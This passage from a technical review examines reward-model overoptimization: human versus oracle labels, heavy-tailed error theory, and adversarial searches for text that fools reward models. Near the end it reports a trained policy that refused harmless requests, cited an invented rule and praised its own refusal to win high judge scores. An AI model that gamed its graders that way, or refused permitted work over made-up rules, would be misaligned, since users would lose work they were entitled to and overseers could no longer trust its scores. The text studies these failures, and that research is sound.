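Human and oracle labels worked almost equally well until labelling stopped, after which the policies trained with oracle labels performed better. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that people guide a policy less well once its behaviour resembles the target, so a proxy trained on their labels generalizes less well to nearly correct behaviour.

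Random mistakes probably don't explain the late gap. If each person independently picked the better clip 70% of the time, the majority of 50 would be right more than 99% of the time. Labellers also agreed more as training went on, so they agreed most when human labels fell behind. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45. Judgments that the labellers shared may have caused some of the gap, although the two policies also produced different clips for labelling after the first round.

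In that first round, people and the oracle judged the same clips. Human labels produced better policies, even though they agreed with the oracle's on only 58% to 75% of pairs. For walking, the early policies reached 0.87 with human labels and 0.69 with the oracle's. The early movements were almost random, and people declared many ties between them, while the oracle always ranked one clip higher, however small the difference. Leaving trivial differences unranked may have helped, as with the B-Pref teacher that declares ties.

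The policy was trained to walk from human labels, but it ran, with both feet leaving the ground. The labellers' 2017 instructions for the walker put moving to the right first and did not mention running, so the policy may have responded faithfully to an incomplete description.

### Crowds that beat the oracle

The largest of these comparisons favours people more than the others do. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 crowdworkers with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. The team showed them worked examples and discarded labels from those who did badly on pairs that experts had also judged. On one driving task, these measures raised agreement with the experts to 98%.

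With 2,000 comparisons per game, policies trained on the crowd's labels outscored those trained on oracle labels in all five Atari games tested. The margin was large in Breakout (33.5 to 3.0) and Q*bert (11,302 to 8,171), but negligible in Pong, Boxing and Enduro. In three driving scenarios, the average success rate was 71% with the crowd's labels, 63% with the oracle's and 70% with a hand-designed reward. On simulated robots, results were mixed and depended heavily on the training algorithm.

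The results for Breakout and Pong seem to contradict those of Ibarz and colleagues, but the studies differ in ways that affect how easily a policy can exploit the reward model. Yuan and colleagues trained their policies on fixed recordings of play, with an algorithm that discourages actions the recordings do not support, so the policies had less opportunity to discover that dropping the ball earns an easy hit. Filtering the labels against expert judgments would also have removed some systematic mistakes before training began. With only three runs per condition, the results do not show which difference mattered more.

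Human labels are still scarce in this field. Some reused datasets contain only 100 to 500 labelled pairs per task, and according to *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), the labellers were domain experts who followed set criteria. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), a paper on drones, assesses its training method with an oracle based on a handcrafted reward.

### What the labellers could see

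The tasks in these comparisons are small, and a person can see most of what matters in them. A clip shows whether a robot has fallen over or a ball has gone past the paddle. When people made mistakes, they usually misjudged which visible events mattered more or could not rank two similar movements. The studies offer little evidence about labellers who lack essential information or whom a policy has learned to mislead, as in later experiments with simulated users.

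The 2017 study deliberately excluded one source of such error. The standard robotics tasks penalize large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because a person watching a clip cannot see torque directly. If they had kept the penalties, even careful labellers would have tended to overrate robots that moved well by using too much force, while the oracle would always have included the penalty.

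## Measuring the tails of reward-model scores

Most of the human mistakes in the control experiments were common ones. An evaluator can also make errors so rare that they barely affect its average accuracy. A policy that selects for high scores will tend to find these errors, and the damage depends on the tail of the error distribution, that is, on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

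### Why rare errors matter under selection

Suppose a judge scores every response correctly, except that it overrates one in 1,000 by enough to beat any correctly scored response. It still ranks about 99.9% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-10 sampling picks an overrated response 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 63% of the time, and best-of-5,000 more than 99% of the time. If the overrating is unrelated to quality, the response picked from 5,000 is hardly better on average than one picked at random.

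Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use an exact formula for this effect. Rank the starting policy's responses by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true worth of responses at rank u. The expected worth of the best-of-n winner is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

The weight n · u^(n−1) concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. At n = 64, half of it lies above roughly the 99th percentile, so for large n only the very top of the ranking matters. More sampling can make the result worse only if Q decreases somewhere.

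Calculations in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) support the same conclusion. They compare a proxy that reverses the order of the best responses with one that reverses the order of the worst. When the proxy misordered the best responses, the policy's win rate looked acceptable at small KL distances but collapsed at larger ones. A proxy that ranked the best responses correctly was enough to guide reinforcement learning.

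### Heavy and light tails

The proxy score is U = V + X, where V is true value (the worth w used earlier) and X is error. For a proxy reward model, X is the total error r − w, and for a human judge it is the evaluator error h − w. In a gold-model experiment, V is instead the gold score, and X is only the proxy error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive λ,

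e^(λx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while a power law such as P(X > x) = x^(−2) has a heavy one. Under this power law, an error above 20 is 4 times rarer than an error above 10. Under the exponential tail e^(−x), it is about 22,000 times rarer.

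Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explained why this matters in a 2023 forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. If V and X are both normal, a very high total usually comes from fairly high values of each, because an extreme value of either is so improbable. If both have heavy tails, a very high total usually comes from a single extreme value, which is almost always the error X when X has the heavier tail.

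### Unlimited reward at almost no distance

Developers often add a KL penalty in the hope that a policy kept close to its starting point cannot exploit the reward model much. Kwa and colleagues proved that this does not hold when the reward has a heavy tail. For any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean at an arbitrarily small KL distance from it.

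The proof moves a little probability onto extreme values. Let q be the original probability that X exceeds t. Raise it to p = 1/t, and leave the relative probabilities above and below t unchanged. The KL distance is then

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

| Tail of the error, P(X > x) | t | Original probability of X > t | KL cost (nats) | Gain in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x^(−2) | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
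| x^(−2) | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0008 | 2.00 |
| e^(−x) | 100 | about 4 × 10^(−44) | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| e^(−x) | 10,000 | about 10^(−4343) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the power law, p/q equals t, so the main term of the KL divergence is (log t)/t, which approaches 0 as t grows. The gain stays near 2 because values above t average 2t. Under the exponential tail, log(p/q) is t − log t, and dividing by t gives a KL divergence close to 1 for large t.

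Moving more probability increases the gain. With p = 100/t, the power law gives a gain of about 200, with a KL distance of 0.13 nats when t is 10,000 and 0.00002 nats when t is 100 million. Kwa and colleagues showed that for light-tailed distributions, a limited KL distance permits only a limited gain, which shrinks to zero along with the distance. In the exponential case, raising the mean by 1 requires a KL distance of at least 0.31 nats.

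The result carries over to language models because a policy generates a response by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the starting policy's rewards have a heavy tail, some policy extremely close to it has an enormous average reward. If the true value V has a light tail, this policy's average V is, in the limit, no higher than the starting policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", where "catastrophic" means that optimization fails to raise V, not that it lowers V.

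This part of the theory assumes that V has a light tail and offers no guarantee otherwise, but it does not assume that X and V are independent. Kwa's forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, calls the independence assumption the weakest part of the earlier analysis.

A policy of this kind would answer normally almost every time and very rarely produce a response with an extremely high score. Someone who read a few hundred of its answers would probably notice nothing unusual. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues thought ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL distance.

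They did produce a failure by giving a reward model an artificial heavy-tailed error. They used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter policy on the reward model's score plus an error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to target a small, fixed KL divergence. The policy first wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat more than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy score passed one billion.

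### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues also proved optimistic results and studied a simpler form of optimization, similar to best-of-n sampling, that keeps only responses with U above a rising threshold. The results need different assumptions.

| Form of optimization | Error X | True value V | Must X and V be independent? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL distance shrinks to zero | Makes U heavy-tailed, with a finite mean | Light-tailed | No | Some policies gain unlimited U, but V ends no higher than at the start |
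| KL penalty weakens to zero | Light-tailed | Light-tailed, with no upper limit | Yes | V grows without limit |
| Threshold on U rises | Subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed | Finite mean, and a sufficiently lighter tail than X | Yes | V returns to its starting average |
| Threshold on U rises | Tail falls faster than any exponential | Finite mean, with no upper limit | Yes | V grows without limit |

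The result for a weakening KL penalty also requires U to have a continuous distribution. The last row generalizes a consequence of Gao and colleagues' variance-ratio formula for normal distributions.

To test the threshold results, Kwa and colleagues ran best-of-n sampling on artificial data, with n up to 65,536. The error X had a quarter of the variance of V, except for one error distribution with infinite variance. With normal errors, V rose throughout. With two standard kinds of heavy-tailed error, V usually peaked when n was about 100 to 1,000 and then declined. So an error that is small on average can make V decline within the range of n that experiments use.

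This danger remains even when the proxy and goal are highly correlated. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) estimated how selective one can safely be when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal. At a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% (equivalent to best-of-7 sampling) can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. If the errors are instead normal, their rough formula allows selection down to about one response in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99.

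Whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail also matters. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results in which optimization remains useful because the goal's tail is heavier.

True value often has an upper limit, though, since an answer cannot be more than fully correct. Gui and colleagues worked out what happens in this case as n grows in best-of-n sampling, again assuming independent errors. With normal errors, the selected answer's average true value approaches the maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off between the starting average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the starting average.

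### When error depends on quality

All the optimistic results assume that a response's error is independent of its value. Kwa and colleagues doubted that this holds in practice, and showed how easily the guarantee fails without it. In their example, the value V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V, and the proxy is exactly right about the best responses. But a score of 6 is far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large positive error than from a response whose value is 6. As selection for high scores gets stronger, the average V therefore levels off. The paper gives its limit as 0, but the limit is 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre responses. If the same error applied at every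 value of V, the average would grow without limit.

Light-tailed error can even make optimization harmful. Gui and colleagues simulated normally distributed errors with higher variance for low-value responses. The highest scores then came increasingly from bad responses, and best-of-n sampling did worse than picking a response at random. In one of these failures, the proxy still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

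*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which the largest errors fall on the least valuable options, and a lighter tail makes the value fall faster. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which value falls without limit, even though the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal and only the thickness of its tail varies. To predict the result, researchers therefore need to know which responses receive the large errors as well as the shape of the error distribution.

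This dependence may explain the decline in the 2022 experiment, which light-tailed, independent errors could not have caused. Kwa and colleagues thought the policies had probably activated features that raised the proxy score but lowered true quality. They also mentioned that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models that appeared light-tailed.

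Independence is probably least realistic for human judges. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's forum post gave the example of an expert who usually judges research proposals well but receives one containing extremely skilful manipulation. The expert's error would not be independent noise, because the proposal was written to cause it. An optimized policy could likewise learn to write bad answers that mislead its raters.

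### What the measurements found

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling model. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling alone to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B-chat.

They checked the tails in two main ways. A normal probability plot sets the sorted scores against the values expected from a normal distribution. Normal scores form a straight line, and a heavy upper tail bends away from it at the top. The Hill estimator uses only the K largest values:

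(1/K) · Σ log(x₍ᵢ₎ / x₍K+1₎), summed over the K largest values

For a power law with P(X > x) proportional to x^(−a), the estimate approaches 1/a as the sample grows, so for a tail of x^(−2) it would approach 0.5. If the estimate never levels off as K changes, the sample provides no evidence of a power law.

| Reward model | Text scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 30,000 random sequences | Approximately normal |
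| Starling, 7 billion parameters | 30,000 random sequences | Ambiguous: heavier than normal, with one outlier and a Hill estimate near 0.20 over part of the range |
| Starling, 7 billion parameters | 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 | Approximately normal, with no stable Hill estimate |

A Hill estimate of 0.20 would correspond to a tail of about x^(−5). However, the estimate fluctuated elsewhere, and Kwa and colleagues considered it compatible with a light tail. They gave more weight to the Llama text because a developer would start from a working language model rather than random tokens.

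A direct search for high-scoring inputs also failed to find a way to gain much reward while staying close to Llama 2 in KL divergence. A policy that gave the search's best input as 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2 and would gain only about 0.026 points of reward.

Samples of this size can still miss a rare problem. If one response in 100,000 receives an enormous score, a sample of 16,000 has an 85% chance of containing none of them. Best-of-60,000 sampling, as in the 2022 experiment, would include at least one for about 45% of prompts. Gui and colleagues proved more generally that a finite pool of responses cannot guarantee that best-of-n sampling will keep improving when n is larger than the pool. In one of their simulations, the error distribution was heavy-tailed by definition, yet best-of-n sampling showed no decline up to n = 512.

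### Later measurements

Work from 2026 largely supports the finding that scores on ordinary text have light tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping the score's original sign. With a power of 8, scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 256 and 6,561.

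The transformation leaves every ranking unchanged, so the proxy agrees with its labeller on as many pairs as before, and best-of-n sampling picks the same responses. But reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores. Under a KL penalty, training on the transformed rewards made a larger model's score rise and then collapse. Two judges that rank responses identically can therefore differ greatly as rewards for reinforcement learning, and measuring pairwise accuracy cannot reveal the difference.

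Zhang and colleagues avoided the collapse by replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making a few responses much more likely. In the power-law example above, moving probability 1/t onto errors above t adds almost nothing to the KL divergence when t is large. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 0.69 nats however large t becomes. Their guarantee covers many heavy tails, including those that fall like e^(−√x), but not power laws. They also showed that best-of-n sampling is less vulnerable to the collapse than KL-penalized training, because n limits how much more likely any response can become.

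In all these runs, the "gold" reward came from another reward model. In a further experiment, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier as a policy was trained against a reward model under a KL penalty. A light tail in the starting policy's scores therefore does not guarantee a light tail later in training.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) computed Hill estimates from 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. They had rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and "heavy" in their paper means that many responses score close to the maximum. Their result shows that the distribution of scores varies a lot between prompts, which a single pooled plot would hide. It does not contradict the finding of light tails, because it is not evidence of unbounded extreme errors.

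Gui and colleagues came closer to measuring errors by using tasks with checkable answers. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt, and checked whether the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct more often than average. It was in 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task. In the six exceptions, all in code generation, the top-scoring programs worked less often than average. With a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of generating just one lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points.

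The spread of the scores in the upper tail did not predict these failures. The researchers tested how well it identified the cases in which a smaller n would help, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The spread scored 0.36, compared with 0.98 for the correctness of top-scoring responses and 0.97 for ordinary ranking accuracy. The comparison is imprecise because a smaller n would have helped in only nine of the 130 cases, but it is a reason not to infer a judge's errors from the shape of its scores.

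### Why the human tail is so hard to measure

None of these studies measured human errors, and Kwa and colleagues did not directly measure reward-model errors either. They measured the reward model's score, U, and argued that if U is light-tailed, the error X probably is too, unless X and the true value V both have heavy tails that cancel, which they considered unusual. Even if this inference about the tail is right, it does not show which responses the judge overrates.

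Scores alone cannot separate a response's true quality, V, from the judges' errors, X. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that adding any amount to V and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Measuring X therefore requires separate information about V. If researchers use expert ratings to estimate V, any mistake by the expert looks like an error shared by all the judges, so a rare, large mistake by the expert could appear as an extreme error in the judges.

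On a scale from 1 to 7, no rating can be more than 6 points too high, so the error has a light tail by definition. The reward therefore can't grow without limit, but optimizing it can still do harm. If ten undeserving answers receive a 7 for every deserving one, selecting answers rated 7 will mostly produce undeserving ones. In the 2019 summarization study, evaluators simply chose among summaries, and their choices still led to the copying.

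The strength of preference behind a rating or a choice need not have such a limit. The Bradley-Terry model represents it as the log odds of preferring one response to the other, which can be arbitrarily large, but comparisons are poor at distinguishing strong preferences from even stronger ones. Suppose that all 50 people who compare two responses prefer the same one. With 95% confidence, at least 94% of similar people would agree, which corresponds to log odds of about 2.8 or more. Log odds of 5 and 500 fit the data about equally well.

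Reward models trained on comparisons have the same problem. The training loss for a correctly ranked pair is 0.007 when the chosen response leads by 5 and 0.00005 when it leads by 10, so training does little to favor one lead over the other. The size of a reward model's most extreme scores must therefore depend heavily on its architecture, its training settings, and how it extrapolates from ordinary responses. A gold model could reproduce human choices on nearly all ordinary pairs and still have quite different tails.

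Collecting more human judgments would help, but it would take a great deal of work. Observing 30 responses from the top 1 in 60,000, the range that the 2022 experiment reached, would take about 1.8 million ratings. At one minute each, that is 30,000 hours. Hsu and colleagues warn that the Hill estimator is unreliable with fewer than about 50 samples. Most studies have fewer than that for any one prompt.

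Random mistakes would further increase the number of ratings needed. If a rater gives a top score by accident 1% of the time, and a systematic error affects one response in 10,000, accidental top scores will outnumber the systematic errors by 100 to 1. Collecting three independent ratings per response would triple the work but remove nearly all the accidents, since all three raters would make this mistake on only one response in a million.

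A more practical test would use code. Researchers could ask people to rate programs by reading them, then run automatic tests to see how many of the top-rated programs work. This would apply the method of Gui and colleagues to human judges. It would show whether the programs people rate highest are worse than average, at least within the range of the sample, but not how people err on questions that have no automatic test.

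Without such data, nobody knows whether gold models' scores have lighter or heavier tails than those of the people they imitate. A gold model may fail to overrate the rare answers that people would greatly overrate, so an experiment that uses it would leave out some of the worst human errors. The success of responses designed to deceive reward models suggests that a gold model may also give extremely high scores to text that no person would like.

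## Responses that fool reward models but not people

Researchers can find a judge's rare, large errors faster by training a policy to find them than by sampling responses at random, using a second judge to check the quality of the responses. Such searches have produced text that leading reward models score highly but people reject. These results matter for gold-model experiments because the gold model is usually a reward model of the same kind.

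### A search for overrated responses

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write responses that one reward model, the target, scored very differently from another: the target's score was high and the other's was very low. The low score suggested that the response might be bad, and a separate judge then checked whether it was. An attempt succeeded if the target scored the new response higher than an ordinary one but the judge rated the ordinary one better.

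The first test followed the 2022 gold-model design. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, was the gold model and relabelled an existing preference dataset. The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter proxies on the new labels, changing only the random seed, and used one as the target. Two similar responses can meet the success criterion by chance, so the researchers added a stricter one. The target had to score the response above the starting policy's average for that prompt, and the gold model had to score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. If gold scores are normally distributed, only about 2.5% of ordinary responses score that low.

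The table gives success rates over 128 prompts, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Source of the responses | Training prompts | Training prompts, strict | Test prompts | Test prompts, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for overrated responses | 99.3% (0.7) | 92.9% (2.3) | 100% (0.0) | 100% (0.0) |
| Ordinary overoptimization | 8.3% (2.4) | 2.9% (1.5) | 7.6% (2.3) | 1.3% (1.0) |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 9.6% (2.6) | 0% (0.0) | 18.8% (3.5) | 0% (0.0) |

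The standard error is zero when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, but 128 successes in 128 attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of about 98%.

For the second row, the researchers trained a policy against the proxy in the usual way for 150 steps, although its performance had peaked at step 50. They remarked that this policy often wrote high-quality responses with "only minor quirks", such as too much formatting. Ordinary training seldom found the proxy's worst errors. The high success rates in the first row therefore show what a deliberate search can do, but are weak evidence of how often a normal training run would find such errors.

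The size of the disagreement between the two proxies was almost unrelated to the gold score on ordinary responses (a correlation of −0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on responses from the search. There, responses that the proxies disagreed about more tended to get lower gold scores. This is partly because the search looked for disagreement, but it also suggests that many of a proxy's most extreme errors depend on chance details of its training.

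### Three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then ran the search against three reward models that did very well on RewardBench, a standard test of how often reward models pick the better of two responses. Four human annotators compared 50 samples for each method without knowing which method produced each response. Two large language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 405B, judged responses to 128 prompts. They judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

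The table shows how often each judge rejected a response that the reward model had preferred, again with standard errors.

| Reward model | Source of the responses | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Search | 100% (0.0) | 99% (0.7) | 99% (0.7) |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Ordinary overoptimization | 20% (5.7) | 32% (4.0) | 14% (3.0) |
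| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | Search | 83% (5.1) | 71% (4.1) | 24% (3.7) |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | Ordinary overoptimization | 24% (6.1) | 7% (2.2) | 3% (1.5) |
| Nemotron, 340 billion parameters | Search | 79% (5.8) | 76% (4.1) | 82% (3.4) |
| Nemotron, 340 billion parameters | Ordinary overoptimization | 18% (5.2) | 23% (3.7) | 19% (3.5) |

Each reward model had a different weakness. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to responses without punctuation. Missing punctuation is a milder fault than the others, since the answer can still be correct and useful. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found wholly meaningless text that the top reward model on RewardBench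 2 gave an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for answers by GPT-5 and −3.4 for random text.

The 70-billion-parameter model was the gold model in the first test, so its scores defined which responses were good. In the test described here, people rejected 83% of the responses it preferred. The first test could not have exposed this weakness because no other model or person judged the responses.

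Llama 3 405B rejected only 24% of the responses that the same reward model overrated, while people rejected 83%. The 59-point difference is about nine times its standard error, so the smaller human sample does not explain it. Bukharin and colleagues warned that the responses may have deceived the model judges too. The rule about order may also have lowered Llama's figure, since a judge whose choice changes when the responses swap places counts as having no preference. An experimenter who relied on Llama 3 405B would have concluded that this reward model was fairly hard to exploit.

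For the same reward model, people also rejected more of the ordinary overoptimized responses than either model judge did, but DeepSeek-R1 rejected more than people did for the other two reward models.

### Retraining on the failures

Bukharin and colleagues tried to fix 8-billion-parameter reward models by adding overrated responses to the training data. They paired each one, as the rejected option, with an ordinary response, so they needed no new human labels. They added about 1,000 such pairs, trained a new reward model from scratch, and searched it for weaknesses again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

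In normal training, policies optimized against the repaired models also kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. The gain was mainly in stability, since the best gold score in the synthetic setting rose only slightly. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The procedure took three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

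Only models graded the policies in these tests. One of them was the 70-billion-parameter reward model that overrates gibberish, so the evidence that retraining helps is weaker than the evidence that the original failures were real.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, pointed out that the earlier study had not tried standard attacks on its repaired models. In their experiments with reward models and the ranking models used in search, training against one kind of manipulation often gave little protection against others. Training against several kinds at once worked better and reduced exploitation in RLHF. They also found that a model could look more robust than it was if the search for failures was too weak. The earlier study's search failed after two rounds of retraining, but this does not prove that few weaknesses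 were left.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledged that the search also had a limitation. It looked for responses on which two reward models disagreed, so it would miss any response that both overrated. Such responses matter most in a gold-model experiment, where one model scores responses for training and another grades the results.

### Classifiers trained on human labels and on ChatGPT's

The three leading reward models were already trained, so it is hard to tell whether their weaknesses depended on who labelled their data. An older experiment, reported in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023), varied the labeller. The researchers wanted to find prompts that would make GPT-3, then a leading language model, produce false statements, and they had to build their own detector of false statements to do it.

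The researchers first collected 20,000 statements written by GPT-3. Two contractors labelled each statement as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) also labelled the statements, and agreed with the human labels on 54% of them. The researchers trained five classifiers on each set of labels to act as the proxy. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, the policy, to write prompts that led GPT-3 to produce text the classifiers would mark as false. The reward also encouraged variety, because otherwise the policy kept writing nearly the same prompt.

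As a further comparison, they used classifiers trained on CREAK, an existing dataset of claims labelled only as true or false.

| Labels used for training | GPT-3's original statements marked false | Text marked false after optimization | What the text was like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, three categories | 30% | 74% | Political claims on subjects common in misinformation |
| ChatGPT, three categories | 17% | 76% | Toxic text or strings of code-like words, with no apparent tendency to be false |
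| CREAK, two categories | 61% | 95% | Toxic and violent text that was mostly neither true nor false |

Optimization succeeded in every case as measured by the proxies, but only the classifiers trained on the contractors' labels led to anything like the false statements the researchers were looking for.

The classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels were easier to exploit than those trained on human labels, even though they imitated their labeller better on ordinary text. On held-out statements, they recognized 63% of those ChatGPT had called false, while the classifiers trained on human labels recognized 44% of those humans had called false. For statements in the "neither" category, the figures were 58% and 19%.

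Casper and colleagues concluded that human labels were key, but one experiment with two runs per condition is weak evidence for a general rule. The two sets of labels differed in quality as well as source. People had labelled as true about 43% of the statements that ChatGPT labelled false. Careless human labels might have produced an equally poor detector. The CREAK result also casts doubt on the conclusion, since people wrote and labelled its claims, yet classifiers trained on them were just as easy to exploit. Casper and colleagues blamed CREAK's lack of a third category, but the ChatGPT labels had one.

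The success with human labels is also less certain than the table suggests. The 74% comes from the classifiers themselves, and the researchers relied on their own reading to judge that the text, much of it garbled, resembled misinformation. Politics was almost absent from the training data. Among the statements labelled false, none mentioned Republicans and one mentioned Democrats. The researchers took the political text as a sign that the classifiers had learned something general about falsehood. It could equally be a milder case of exploitation, in which training led the policy to an unfamiliar subject that the classifiers happened to mark as false.

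Finally, the policy exploited classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels, not ChatGPT itself. If the researchers had shown ChatGPT the strings of code-like words, it might well have answered "neither", so the failure could have been mostly proxy error. By contrast, AlpacaFarm found overoptimization with human labels but not with GPT-4's. Labels from a model can therefore make a proxy easier or harder to exploit, depending on the model, the task and how extensively the policy searches.

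### What the gold score can hide

The experiments on the three reward models support a firmer conclusion, because there people judged the responses themselves. A reward model that agrees with people on most ordinary pairs can still have weaknesses that hardly any person shares. The earlier division of error into two parts leaves no place for this, since it assumes that the labeller is either human or a perfect substitute. With a gold score g between the human value h and the proxy score r, the total error has three parts:

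r − w = (h − w) + (g − h) + (r − g)

The term g − h is the difference between the gold model's score and the judgment of the people it replaces. A gold-model experiment measures only r − g. If a policy finds responses with a large g − h, which the gold model scores higher but people would like less, the experiment shows an improvement where human evaluation would have shown overoptimization.

Defenders of the design can reply that the policy never trains against the gold model, which only scores the result. A weakness in the gold model then matters only if the proxy shares it, because optimization does not favor responses that the proxy does not reward.

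The risk that a response fools both the proxy and the gold model depends on how much their weaknesses overlap. Suppose each model overrates one response in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both overrate only one response in a million, and a best-of-1,000 sample has about a 0.1% chance of containing one. If the proxy has learned half of the gold model's weaknesses from its labels, both overrate one response in 2,000, and the chance rises to about 39%.

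### Whether exploits carry over to the grader

Some evidence favours the reply. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether responses that exploited one leading reward model also exploited the others. They found weak transfer involving the 27-billion-parameter model and none between the two Nemotron models, which have 70 billion and 340 billion parameters. But the experiment's design explains part of this result. When they attacked the 340-billion-parameter model, they searched for responses that the 70-billion-parameter model scored low, so those responses could hardly have transferred to it. The lack of transfer from the 70-billion-parameter model to the 340-billion-parameter model is better evidence, because that search used a different second model.

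*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that a judge can stay reliable if it takes no part in the optimization. GPT-3.5 acted as both writer and judge, rewriting 23 college application essays over five rounds and scoring each new version. Three human annotators scored every essay by the same written criteria. The model's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. But when the same model scored each essay without the earlier conversation, its ratings stayed close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the writer and judge were given different amounts of the conversation, and it was smaller with GPT-4. Sharing an underlying model was therefore not enough to make the judge outside the conversation repeat the mistake of the judge inside it. However, the experiment tested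 only very light optimization, with five rounds of rewriting and no change to the model's parameters.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges on the scores it gave responses, on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps. In this stage, they used the gold judge only to grade the policies' responses.

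When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, the gold judge did what a good reference should and rejected responses that the smaller judges overrated. The policies earned nearly perfect scores from the judges they trained against, while their gold scores collapsed. Using larger training judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the collapse.

The result was different for judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters that had also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. The gold scores of policies trained against them rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. By the usual standard of a gold-model experiment, these judges had solved overoptimization.

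Liu and colleagues then read the responses. One policy, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule against them and praise its own refusal. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful, it did not write one. The researchers found the same strategy throughout about 100 examples. They had already worded the gold judge's instructions to guard against manipulation, and further changes did not stop the judge from giving these responses high scores.

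The responses also scored well with GPT-4.1, a judge that played no part in training. When GPT-4.1 judged the creative writing section of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, the policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Policies built on two other models did less well on this benchmark.

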